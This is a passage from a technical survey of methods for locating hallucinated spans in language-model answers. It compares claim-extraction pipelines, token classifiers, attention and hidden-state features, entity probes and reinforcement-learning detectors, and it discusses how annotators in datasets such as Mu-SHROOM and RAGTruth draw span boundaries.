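If the extractor copies text from the answer instead of rewriting it, an ordinary text search finds the claim's position. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, instructs its extractor to copy claims exactly, even if they look implausible. The first nine words of the Curie sentence form a complete sentence, so the extractor can copy them as a claim, and a search for that claim returns [1, 46].

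The other two claims are harder to extract because, under HallDetect's prompt, each claim must be both a standalone sentence and an exact copy of text in the answer. "Curie discovered polonium" is a standalone sentence but appears nowhere in the answer, so the extractor has to break one of the two instructions.

HallDetect then cuts the source document into pieces at five scales, from the whole text down to sixteenths. A small classifier estimates whether each piece implies or contradicts the claim, and the claim's score is

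score(claim) = (highest probability that any piece implies it) − (highest probability that any piece contradicts it)

HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. It also keeps the source passage that most strongly contradicted the claim. In the paper's worked example, "Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion" scores −0.68, and HallDetect links it to a source sentence in which the mayor praises the expansion's effect on commuting times.

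The paper calls this a "claim-to-span" trail, but the spans are in the source document, not the answer. A reader who sees "1911" in the source next to "1913" in the claim will spot the wrong word, but HallDetect doesn't mark it. The evaluation tested only verdicts on whole answers, not localization. On one set of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96 to 100 percent of the hallucinated ones, depending on the extractor, but 36 to 42 percent of the summaries it flagged were not hallucinated.

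Exact copying also causes problems during checking. The classifier may receive "She was the first woman to receive it" without the context that shows who "she" is or what "it" refers to. The paper identifies pronouns separated from their antecedents as the pipeline's main bottleneck, because they produce false contradictions.

A detector can avoid marking whole claims by copying only the wrong part. The UCSC team's direct extraction method gives a model the answer and the evidence, prompts it for the unsupported segments, "as short as possible", and locates them in the answer by exact search. Ideally, this returns "1913". *BALTO* (2026) also extracts error segments, but uses the entire claim when it cannot isolate the wrong part. A short string may occur more than once, however. If the biography correctly mentions 1913 somewhere else, the search needs more information to identify the wrong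 occurrence.

### Asking a model where the claim came from

The remaining approach is to give a language model the answer and the false claim, and ask which words in the answer state that claim. The UCSC team did this in a third pipeline, which turns the evidence into a knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them), splits the answer into facts, and checks each fact against the graph. A model then maps each false fact to the parts of the answer that state it.

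Taken literally, that request is for the words that state the claim, so the correct response for the Curie sentence is all nine words. A model that guesses the purpose of the request might return only "1913".

The team compared the three pipelines on the English part of the Mu-SHROOM competition data. They retrieved evidence by searching with either the question or the claims in the answer. The last column gives the correlation between a system's confidence and the share of annotators who marked the text.

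| Search used | Pipeline | IoU, validation set | IoU, test set | Correlation, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct extraction | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Question | Direct extraction | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Question | Minimal correction | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Question | Fact checking, then fact-to-span mapping | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Claims | Direct extraction | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claims | Minimal correction | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
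| Claims | Fact checking, then fact-to-span mapping | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Fact-to-span mapping did far worse than the alternatives, and even direct extraction without evidence scored twice as high. After checking the output by hand, the team concluded that the pipeline identified false facts reasonably well but that the mapping was "extremely unreliable".

That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mapping method. Direct extraction and fact checking ran on GPT-4o-mini, while minimal correction ran on o1. The verification also differed, since one pipeline used a graph, which can lose details such as dates, and the others used the evidence as text. A cleaner experiment would give each mapping method the same list of false facts.

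*TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that marking every character of every answer scores 0.35 on the same test set. Any prediction that covers all the hallucinated text scores at least that much. A pipeline that scores 0.22 must therefore be leaving a good deal of hallucinated text unmarked, either because the fact check missed the error or because the mapping selected the wrong words. Marking all the words that state a claim, rather than only those that make it false, would make the spans too wide, but that alone can't explain the score.

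### Using claims without mapping them back

Anschütz and colleagues' system uses atomic claims but doesn't have to map them back to the words of the answer. GPT-4o extracts the claims, replaces pronouns with names and translates everything into English. The system searches Wikipedia for each claim and selects the most relevant sentences. Given the claims and this evidence, GPT-4o then goes through the original answer one sentence at a time and assigns each word a probability of being hallucinated.

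The claims are used only to find evidence, so the extractor can rewrite them heavily without affecting the span boundaries. The final prompt also includes an explicit instruction to identify the words that make the statement false. In its example, which is similar to the Curie case, an answer gives a date in January 1972 but the correct year is 2009, so only "1972" counts as hallucinated.

This part of the system scored an IoU of 0.465 on the English test set, and 0.525 when combined with a smaller model trained on annotated answers. The first figure is about twice the score of the UCSC team's fact-checking pipeline. The two systems used different models and different evidence, so the comparison is only weak evidence that splitting an answer into claims is not what makes the boundaries inaccurate. The approach often marked nothing where there was an error, and in Chinese it scored 0.25, when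 marking everything would have scored 0.48. Anschütz and colleagues suspect that the long answers and the translation into English caused the low Chinese score.

Another way to avoid mapping is to split the answer itself into segments. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, consider even a 5 percent failure rate in matching unacceptable for many applications. Their program starts a new segment at each punctuation mark or common function word, unless the word before it was also one. The Curie sentence yields "in Chemistry", "in 1913", "for discovering polonium" and "and radium", among others. Each segment's position is known from the start, and the splitting takes 0.2 percent as long as generating the text.

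Dentan and colleagues call the segments claims, but a segment such as "in 1913" is neither true nor false by itself, so an annotator has to read the whole answer to decide which segment contains the error. In their dataset, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did this independently, using passages from a relevant Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept only the answers on which the two models agreed completely. They chose not to label individual tokens because the boundaries would be arbitrary. For example, if an answer gives a wrong price of "$1,699", the dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the correct price.

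### Split, borrowed and missing words

The words that state a claim aren't always next to each other. "Curie discovered radium" occupies three separate pieces of the Curie sentence, and a single span from the first piece to the last would cover the entire sentence. Hirsch and colleagues keep such pieces separate. One of their examples joins "Exposing students to texts from different religions" to "promoting understanding", with seventeen words in between. Anschütz and colleagues merge marked words that are close together and have similar scores, which gives tidier highlights but can also mark a correct word between them. If both elements in "polonium and radium" were wrong, merging would mark the "and" too.

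Decontextualization creates a different problem. When "She was the first woman to receive it" becomes "Curie was the first woman to receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the name and the prize match only words in the previous sentence. Hirsch and colleagues deliberately include those earlier words in the span, since a reader who wants evidence about "she" needs evidence about Curie. This is usually a bad idea for marking errors, because if the claim were false, the highlight would also cover the name and the prize, which are both correct.

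Sometimes, however, the error is in the borrowed words, as when the extractor adds "which she won in 1913" to this claim. A mapping restricted to the claim's own sentence would then mark correct text, while one that follows the borrowed words would reach the error. A system could handle both cases by recording where each added word came from and checking the added information separately.

Some false claims are implied by an answer without being stated in the same words. "The 1913 chemistry laureate, Marie Curie" implies that Curie won the prize in 1913, but contains neither "won" nor "prize". Alignment would still find "1913" there. It would fail on "Ten years after her 1903 physics prize, Curie won the chemistry prize". An extractor could reasonably turn this into "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1913", and the algorithm would align every content word except "1913". By the coverage figures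 above, this is a near-complete match, even though the only unmatched word is the wrong one. The error in the answer is "Ten", which should be "Eight", and comparing the wording would not connect it to "1913". Minimal correction can find the error because it starts from the answer and identifies what would have to change.

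## Detectors that mark spans directly

A detector can mark the answer's words directly instead of checking claims, which avoids errors in matching claims to those words. Most of these detectors give each token a probability of being hallucinated and join neighbouring tokens into spans. In others, a language model trained for the task lists the incorrect words. The UCSC team's direct extraction is similar but lacks this training. The detectors also differ in their input. Some compare the answer with supplied evidence, while others use a language model's internal activity as it processes the answer.

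### Giving each token a probability

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built one of the simplest detectors of this kind. LettuceDetect uses ModernBERT, an encoder, which is a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers instead of writing new text. An encoder processes the whole text at once, so the numbers for "1913" can reflect the words on both sides of it. There are four steps:

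1. Join the source documents, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. Run the encoder over this input.
3. Convert the numbers for each answer token into a probability that the token is hallucinated.
4. Mark every token whose probability is above 0.5, and merge consecutive marked tokens into one span.

Kovács and Recski trained it on RAGTruth's human annotations. During training, only the answer's tokens count towards the model's error.

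In this design a span starts and ends wherever the probability crosses the threshold. Suppose the model splits the year in the Curie sentence into two tokens and produces these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Token | "Chemistry" | "in" | "19" | "13" | "for" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector marks "1913". At 0.4 it marks "in 1913", and at 0.7 it marks only "13". All three spans identify the same error, and the score of "in" determines whether the detector marks the smallest phrase or the phrase containing it.

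Kovács and Recski measured the overlap with human marks by F1, which combines span precision with recall, the share of hallucinated characters that the detector marks. On RAGTruth, the larger version of LettuceDetect, with 396 million parameters, scored 0.589, while GPT-4 Turbo, given only a prompt, scored 0.283. GPT-4 Turbo had slightly higher recall, 0.609 against 0.540, but over 80 percent of the text it marked was not hallucinated. LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. The original models work only in English, but *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes later versions for seven languages, and adds Danish and Icelandic.

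Detectors for other languages need training data, and human annotation is expensive. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) automated the annotation to build PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages. Other models then answered the questions without seeing the passages and made many natural errors. GPT-4o marked whatever was inconsistent with the passage or the correct answer. This produced 63,792 training examples, and the labelling cost about $535. On 100 English answers, GPT-4o's marks had an IoU of 0.71 with the combined marks of three people, while the people averaged 0.77 with one another.

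Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT, a multilingual encoder, on PsiloQA with LettuceDetect's settings. On the test set, its IoU was 0.71 in English and averaged 0.62 over the 14 languages. The smaller LettuceDetect model scored 0.43 in English.

They also tried converting claim verdicts into spans. GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them, and each token's score depended on how often it appeared in unsupported claims. A token that appeared in every claim stayed unmarked. The average IoU was only 0.24, consistent with the UCSC team's experience of mapping facts back to text. The comparison favours mmBERT, though, because it was trained on tens of thousands of examples labelled by the same process as the test set, while the claim pipeline had no such training in where GPT-4o puts span boundaries.

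### Using the activity of a second model

Some detectors use a language model's internal values instead of the text itself. In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) use attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They hypothesized that these weights become unbalanced around hallucinations.

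The model that wrote the answer may be closed to outsiders, so Ogasa and Arase run the prompt, source and answer through a second model, such as Llama-3-8B, and collect its weights. They then compute three features for each answer token:

- How much attention the token receives from later tokens, on average.
- How evenly that attention is spread over the later tokens.
- How evenly the token spreads its own attention over earlier tokens.

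If the answer has T tokens and a(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j, the first feature is

average incoming attention of token j = (1/(T − j + 1)) × sum over i from j to T of i × a(i, j)

The factor i is needed because later tokens divide their attention among more predecessors. Entropy, scaled by its maximum possible value, measures how evenly the attention is spread. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 sets of attention weights each, so at three numbers per set, every token gets 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. A small trained network converts these numbers into labels.

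The last layer of that network is a conditional random field (CRF), which scores a whole sequence of labels instead of one token at a time. The score adds up how well each label fits its token and how plausible each pair of neighbouring labels is. If "polonium and radium" were entirely wrong, a simple threshold might leave out "and" and produce two spans, whereas a CRF would tend to include "and" and produce one. The CRF should have less effect on where a span starts and ends. Extending a span by one token doesn't change the number of switches between "hallucinated" and "sound", so the decision still depends largely on that token's own score.

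In one of Ogasa and Arase's examples, a summary says that parks are free "on April 18-19 and 25-26", and the human annotation covers that whole phrase. Their detector marks the same phrase, including "and", but leaves out "on".

With features from Llama-3-8B, the detector had a higher token-level F1 than a fine-tuned version of the same model on summaries (0.445 against 0.416) and descriptions of structured data (0.553 against 0.504), but a lower one on question answering (0.563 against 0.597). In question answering, it found 74 percent of the tokens in plainly invented additions but only 4 percent of those in plain contradictions. The fine-tuned model found only 8 percent of the contradicting tokens, so attention features don't fully explain the misses. Contradictions made up just 501 of the 6,263 hallucinated tokens in that test, and if they were as rare in training, both detectors had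 few examples to learn from.

### Tagging where a span begins

The detectors described so far use two labels, "hallucinated" and "sound". Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, use three: "beginning", "inside" and "outside". If "1913" is split into two tokens, "19" should be labeled "beginning", "13" "inside", and everything else in the sentence "outside". This scheme can separate adjacent errors, and it requires the detector to learn where a span starts.

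Like Ogasa and Arase, they take their features from a language model that processes the answer, but they use its hidden states, the numbers each layer computes for a token. They join the numbers from five selected attention layers and five selected feed-forward layers, then train several classifiers on them. A conditional random field (CRF) rules out impossible label sequences, such as "inside" straight after "outside".

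The first token of a hallucinated span is hard to detect. In answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 2.4 percent of tokens start a hallucination. Adding a conditional random field (CRF) to one classifier raised its precision on these tokens from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered its recall from 0.40 to 0.24. The best F1 for start tokens in any of the tests was 0.51. That detector found two thirds of the start tokens, but more than half of the ones it predicted were wrong.

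F1 is much higher for the "inside" label, at up to 0.80 on answers by TinyLlama, but giving that label to every token would score 0.73, because 57 percent of the tokens in those answers have it. Gupta and Buscaldi don't report how often a predicted span ends in the right place.

They also found, more surprisingly, that another model's hidden states can be more useful than those of the model that wrote the answer. For span starts in SmolLM2's answers, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, was 0.362 with SmolLM2's own states and 0.471 with those of Gemma 2, a slightly larger model. Random guessing would give 0.024.

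As an observer, the smaller SmolLM2 also scored slightly higher on Mistral-7B's answers (0.242) than Mistral-7B did on its own (0.221). That test had only 57 starts and one training run, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The choice of layers also seems to matter little. A random selection did as well as or better than the layers Gupta and Buscaldi had picked, which were those where sound and hallucinated text differed most.

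### Writing out the wrong words

A language model can also list the hallucinated passages as text. *RAGTruth* (2024) introduces a dataset of annotated answers and fine-tunes a relatively small language model on them to do this. The prompt contains the source and the answer, and the model outputs a list of hallucinated passages, which is empty if there are none. For the Curie sentence, the list should contain only "1913", which a text search then locates in the answer, as in direct extraction.

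The boundary is where the model starts and stops copying. The model produces each passage as one string, with no threshold, so it is unlikely to mark only some of the digits in a year. But the output has no probabilities, so a user can't adjust how much text is marked, and the search has the same problem with repeated strings as it does for copied claims. In Kovács and Recski's comparison, the RAGTruth detector, based on Llama-2-13B, scored an F1 of 0.527, a little below LettuceDetect, which is about 30 times smaller.

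*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) introduces FAVA, which avoids the search. FAVA retrieves documents related to the answer, and an editing model then writes out the whole answer again, adding tags around each error, the type of error and, where possible, a correction. Ideally, the Curie sentence comes back with "1913" tagged for deletion and "1911" inserted. The tags mark the position, so it doesn't matter whether "1913" also appears elsewhere.

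When a model marks spans by rewriting the text with tags, the rest of the text has to match the original, or the positions shift. PsiloQA's automatic annotation used this kind of tagging, and Rykov and colleagues had to discard examples in which GPT-4o's text, with the tags removed, no longer matched the original answer.

A language model created FAVA's synthetic training examples by inserting errors of known types into text. This provides exact boundaries and corrections with little human work, but the inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make naturally. Fine-tuning on these examples still seems to help more than model size. *FRED* (2025) fine-tuned Phi-4, a small model, on the FAVA data, and the tuned model detected every type of error better than OpenAI's larger o3. These results measure the detection of error types, not the placement of tags.

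### Rewarding a model for accurate spans

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the annotated list. Su and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Their method, RL4HS, lets the model reason in writing before it lists the wrong passages, and rewards it for how well the list matches the human annotations.

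Their first experiment suggested that reasoning might help. Prompting Qwen2.5-7B to reason, without further training, barely changed its score on a single attempt. But when they ran the model many times and kept the best attempt, the score improved much more with reasoning than without. The model could produce good answers but not reliably, which is the kind of problem reinforcement learning can address.

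The reward for an attempt is 1 if the answer has no hallucination and the model lists none. Otherwise it is the F1 between the predicted and the annotated characters. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, makes 16 attempts at each answer and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

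This favours finding nothing, because an empty list is much easier to get exactly right than a span. The following invented example uses groups of four attempts, one group for a correct version of the Curie sentence and one for the version with the wrong year:

| Year in the sentence | What the attempt marks | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 (correct) | nothing | 1 | +1.00 |
| 1911 (correct) | nothing | 1 | +1.00 |
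| 1911 (correct) | "1911" | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1911 (correct) | "polonium" | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1913 (wrong) | "1913" | 1 | +1.71 |
| 1913 (wrong) | the first nine words | 0.16 | −0.31 |
| 1913 (wrong) | "polonium" | 0 | −0.70 |
| 1913 (wrong) | nothing | 0 | −0.70 |

Over both sentences, marking nothing has an average advantage of +0.43, and marking something averages −0.26. The attempt that marks the first nine words finds the error, but training still makes it less likely because its boundaries are too wide. Su and colleagues found the same bias toward marking nothing in Qwen2.5-7B's attempts on all three RAGTruth tasks. As training went on, precision remained fairly high while recall fell.

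Giving a smaller reward for a correct empty list has no effect, because the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If the two rewards of 1 for the correct sentence become 0.5, the standard deviation also halves, and the advantages stay at +1 and −1. Su and colleagues therefore scale the advantage after this division. Their class-aware version multiplies every advantage from an answer without hallucinations by 0.5, a value they chose on validation data. In the example, the averages shrink to +0.10 for marking nothing and −0.06 for marking something.

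The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three tasks, were as follows:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on annotated lists | 0.541 | 0.470 | 0.501 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.649 | 0.473 | 0.542 |
| Reinforcement learning, class-aware | 0.629 | 0.512 | 0.559 |

Most of the improvement over fine-tuning comes from reinforcement learning itself. The class-aware change lowers precision slightly and raises recall, and its benefit is clear only on descriptions of structured data, where F1 rose from 0.563 to 0.604. F1 stayed level on summaries (0.512 and 0.509), and its rise on question answering, from 0.550 to 0.564, is well within the variation between runs.

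Su and colleagues also tried removing the division by the standard deviation and directly lowering the reward for a correct empty list. The best F1 from this was 0.547, slightly above unadjusted reinforcement learning but below the class-aware version.

They attribute the improvement to learned reasoning. That is plausible, but the fine-tuned model had neither the reasoning nor the reward, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Comparison with a model trained on the same reward but without written reasoning would isolate the effect of the reasoning.

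The larger version of RL4HS, with 14 billion parameters, reached 0.583, compared with 0.512 for o3 and 0.422 for GPT-5. GPT-5 found 71 percent of the hallucinated characters, but only 30 percent of what it marked was hallucinated according to the annotators. Some of that gap may arise because the prompt only asked for "hallucinated spans" and didn't explain RAGTruth's conventions for how much to mark. o3 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

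### Predicting hidden words from the source

If a source supports a hidden word, a model should be able to guess the word from that source. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) uses this idea to find hallucinations and to show the reader which part of the source to check.

One detector hides each token of the answer in turn. ModernBERT processes the source together with the remaining answer, and the detector finds the source token whose embedding is most similar to the one at the hidden position. The hidden token counts as supported if the similarity is at least 0.68 and as hallucinated otherwise. The detector marks a word only if all its tokens count as hallucinated. This rule prevents it from marking only part of a year, but it also leaves a whole word unmarked when just one of its tokens is supported.

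Yamada and Arase train their model on RAGTruth's hallucination labels, without annotation of which source words support which answer words. They hide whole phrases and train the model towards high similarity for sound phrases and low similarity for hallucinated ones. As a by-product, the model learns to link answer words to source words. In one example, it links "found" in the answer to "located" in the source.

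The method detects inventions much better than contradictions. In question answering, it found about 88 percent of the characters in evident inventions but only 14 percent of those in evident contradictions. Yamada and Arase suggest that the source usually contains text closely related to a contradiction, which raises the similarity between the two.

Suppose the source for the Curie sentence dates the prize to 1911 and the year is a single token. With the year hidden, the model processes "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in ___ for discovering polonium and radium", finds "1911" in the source and returns a high similarity. The result would be the same if the hidden word were "1913", because the procedure never compares the hidden word with the one it finds. Adding that comparison would catch the wrong year, but it would have to allow for paraphrases such as "found" and "located".

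The link can still help a reader. Someone who checks "1913" and is taken to "1911" will notice the error even if the detector hasn't marked it. One author judged the links for 700 words. About three quarters of the links for sound words led to the exact evidence or a relevant sentence. The detector had missed 32 of the 41 contradicted words.

### Flagging names and dates as the model writes

All the detectors above were tested on finished answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted a detector that works while the answer is being written, without searching for evidence. CH-Wang and colleagues had earlier done something similar for text based on a source document. Obeso and colleagues limited the task to entities such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has fairly clear boundaries and a detector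 can assess it as soon as it appears.

Obeso and colleagues had several models write long answers to questions about people, court cases, scientific topics and literature with citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for each one and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels count as hallucinated. In the Curie sentence, the entities would probably be "Curie", "Nobel Prize in Chemistry", "1913", "polonium" and "radium", with only the year labelled as hallucinated.

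The labels are useful but noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with the labels on 84 percent of them. In a second test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into text paraphrased from Wikipedia. The labelling process caught 80.6 percent of the errors but also flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities.

**Training the probes.** A probe is a small classifier attached to a language model. The simplest version takes the hidden state h of a token from a layer near the end of the model and computes

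p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned and σ converts the result into a probability. The language model has already computed h in order to write the next token, so the extra cost is negligible. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's own layers, known as LoRA adapters. These can change what the model writes, but a penalty on such changes kept the effect small in an 8-billion-parameter model with little loss in detection.

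A label on a whole entity can cover more text than the error. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two training objectives. The first compares every token's score with the label of its entity, and the second compares only the highest token score in the entity with that label. Training starts with the first and gradually shifts to the second. By the end, the detector has to give a high score to only one token in a hallucinated entity, but it should still score every token in a supported entity low.

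**Results on long answers.** The evaluation also gives each entity the highest score of any of its tokens. These results are for Llama-3.3-70B on long factual answers. AUC is another name for AUROC, and recall is measured at the threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of supported entities.

| Method | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between repeated answers) | 0.71 | 0.39 |
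| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The probes did equally well on long medical answers, a type of text they had not been trained on. If an answer has 100 entities and 20 are hallucinated, the best probe, with a recall of 0.72, would still miss about 6 of those 20 and wrongly flag 8 correct ones.

The highest-token rule also means that these figures don't measure boundary accuracy. The evaluation supplies the start and end of each entity, so a probe that scores "13" high and "19" low gets full credit for "1913". False alarms outside the labelled entities don't count. To highlight errors in a new answer, a program would need to find the entities first or apply a threshold to each token, and a threshold could easily mark only "13".

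The restriction to entities leaves out false relations between real entities, such as "Irène Joliot-Curie gave birth to Marie Curie." Claude sometimes labelled a longer phrase in such cases, so the probes may catch some of these errors, but with less certain boundaries.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop a model mid-answer. On short factual questions, the system abandoned an answer as soon as any token scored above a threshold. The answers it completed were more often correct, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical for real use.

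### Choosing between the designs

The designs make quite different demands on whoever runs them:

| Design | Access to a model's internals | Evidence needed | Work for each answer | Suited to use during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token classifier (LettuceDetect, PsiloQA's model) | none | source text | one pass of a small encoder | no |
| Attention features | any open model | source text | one pass of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model | no |
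| Beginning-inside-outside tagger | any open model | none beyond the prompt | one pass of a language model, with heavy memory use | no |
| List of wrong passages (RAGTruth's model, RL4HS) | none | source text | a language model writes a list, sometimes after reasoning | no |
| Tagged edits (FAVA) | none | retrieved documents | a search, then a rewrite of the whole answer | no |
| Masked prediction | none | source text | one encoder pass per token of the answer | no |
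| Entity probes | the writing model, or another open one | none, except to label training data | almost nothing extra | yes |

A probe can work without access to the model that wrote the answer, because it can use the internals of another model run on the same text. Obeso and colleagues' probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on text by other models. However, running a separate model over the answer gives up most of the savings in computation.

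Detection during generation is also limited because a probe can use only the text up to the current token, while an encoder can use the whole answer. If a sentence began "In 1913, Curie won", a probe would have to score the year before the model had generated the name of the prize.

Five of the detectors have scores on the same RAGTruth test answers. The figures are F1 by characters, except for attention features, where the unit is the token:

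| Detector | Question answering | Descriptions of data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth's fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 0.582 | 0.535 | 0.386 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.446 |
| Attention features, unadjusted weights | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.427 |
| Masked prediction | 0.548 | not tested | 0.403 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 0.548 | 0.626 | 0.576 |

RL4HS is well ahead on summaries, and LettuceDetect is ahead on question answering at a small fraction of the size. But small differences in score between papers don't mean much. Ogasa and Arase fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to find hallucinated spans in RAGTruth and got an F1 score of 0.597 on question answering. Yamada and Arase fine-tuned a similar model for the same task and got 0.398. The two teams used slightly different models, training settings and scoring units, and these details affected the score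 more than most of the design choices in the table.

The test answers also vary in length. RAGTruth's answers average 136 to 199 tokens, depending on the task, or about one long paragraph or a few short ones. PsiloQA consists of short answers to factual questions, and Gupta and Buscaldi used only PsiloQA-style answers and RAGTruth's question answering. Only Obeso and colleagues built and tested their detector mainly on long, multi-paragraph answers.

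One set of experiments suggests that success on short answers only partly carries over to long text. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, and training on more short examples didn't close the gap. When probes trained on long text were tested on short answers, the AUC drop was less than 0.05.

Rykov and colleagues found a similar pattern for token classifiers. After training on PsiloQA's English examples, mmBERT had an IoU of 0.59 on the English Mu-SHROOM answers but only 0.31 on HalluEntity's ChatGPT biographies. The two sets differ in labelling rules as well as length, and HalluEntity's rules would somewhat lower the overlap for a detector trained on other conventions, even on short texts.

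## Annotating spans, and why annotators disagree

Gold spans are the hallucinated spans in a dataset's reference annotation. Researchers train detectors on them and score detectors against them, so a detector can lose points just because the annotators drew their boundaries differently. There are two main ways to make gold spans. People can mark the errors in answers that a model wrote, or a program can insert errors into correct text and record their positions. (PsiloQA used a cheaper version of the first method, with GPT-4o in place of people.)

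### How people mark errors

Mu-SHROOM, the 14-language competition, uses Wikipedia as its evidence. For most languages the organizers read 200 Wikipedia pages, wrote one factual question about each and had open models answer it. For each question they kept one fluent, relevant answer that seemed to contain something worth marking, so errors are probably more common in Mu-SHROOM than in the models' ordinary output. The annotators saw the question, the answer and the Wikipedia page. They could look at other Wikipedia articles, but not search the web or rely on what they already knew.

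*SemEval-2025 Task 3* asked annotators to mark "only the minimum number of characters in the text that should be edited/deleted". It also asked them to prefer content words over function words, but this was "not a strict guideline", so both "1913" and "in 1913" are defensible in the Curie sentence.

For RAGTruth, annotators compared each answer with the documents or data that the model had received. They marked the spans with hallucinated information and labeled each one as a contradiction or an unsupported addition, and as evident or subtle, which gave four types. These spans can be long. According to the source in one *RAGTruth* example, 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer recommends an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the gold span is that whole 58-character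 phrase.

Two much smaller repairs would work. One changes "20" and "32" to "24" and "30", and the other deletes "for the best pictures". The gold span covers both, so the annotator doesn't have to choose between them. But a detector that marked only the two wrong numbers would have an IoU of 4/58, or 0.07.

FAVABench, the test set in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, ties the extent of a span to the type of error. An "entity" error is a single wrong entity whose replacement would correct the whole sentence. If an answer says that the footballer Lionel Messi was born on June 12, 1987, changing "12" to "24" corrects it. A "relation" error is a wrong verb, preposition or adjective. The other four types are contradictory sentences, inventions, subjective statements and unverifiable ones. These can take up all or part of a sentence and are usually fixed by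 removing them. Annotators who disagree about the type will therefore often disagree about the extent too. In the Curie sentence, an annotator who sees an entity error marks one word, while one who sees a contradictory sentence marks all fourteen.

| | Mu-SHROOM | RAGTruth | FAVABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Wikipedia | documents or data given to the model | web pages |
| What annotators mark | characters | spans, with one of four error types | spans, with one of six error types and a possible correction |
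| Annotators | at least 3 per answer, up to 12 in English | 2 per answer, with degrees in English, communications or similar | 2 per answer, from a pool of 20 trained students |
| Reported agreement | 0.49 in English, 0.51 to 0.87 in other languages (test sets) | 91.8% on answers, 78.8% on spans | 75.1% on whether a sentence has an error, 60.3% on its type |

The datasets also treat disagreements differently. Mu-SHROOM takes a majority vote on every character. RAGTruth sends an answer to a third review if the two annotations differ considerably, so small differences in boundaries may well remain. FAVABench treats span annotation as subjective, so it scores detectors only on whether they find the right types of error in each sentence.

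*FaithBench* (2024) also collected spans without using them to score detectors. It covers summaries by ten language models, and most of its annotations include a written reason. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), FaithBench's 75 articles came from cases where automatic detectors disagreed most, so they are harder than average. Annotators could label a span "unwanted" if the article contradicted or didn't support it, "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by world knowledge, and "questionable" if the classification was unclear. Agreement on "benign" and "questionable" was low. An annotator has to know that a statement is true before calling it benign, so some of this disagreement may reflect differences in what the annotators knew.

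An older approach is to label every token. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) count a token as hallucinated if the input doesn't contain its content, and they collected human-annotated test sets. Annotators don't have to choose where a span starts and ends, but they still have to decide about words such as "in". Suppose the output says "in 1913". Arguably only "1913" is hallucinated if the input says "in 1911", but if the input has no date, "in" is unsupported too.

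### From several annotators to one label

Mu-SHROOM turns its annotations into two kinds of label. A character's soft label is the share of annotators who marked it. Its hard label is "hallucinated" if more than half marked it, so a tie counts as not hallucinated. Suppose three annotators follow different conventions for the Curie sentence, so one marks "1913", one marks "in 1913" and one marks the whole claim.

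| Text | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|
| "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" | 0.33 | not hallucinated |
| "in" (before the year) | 0.67 | hallucinated |
| "1913" | 1.00 | hallucinated |
| "for discovering polonium and radium" | 0.00 | not hallucinated |

The hard label is "in 1913". With three nested spans, as here, the majority vote always selects the middle one, even if nobody would call that convention the best.

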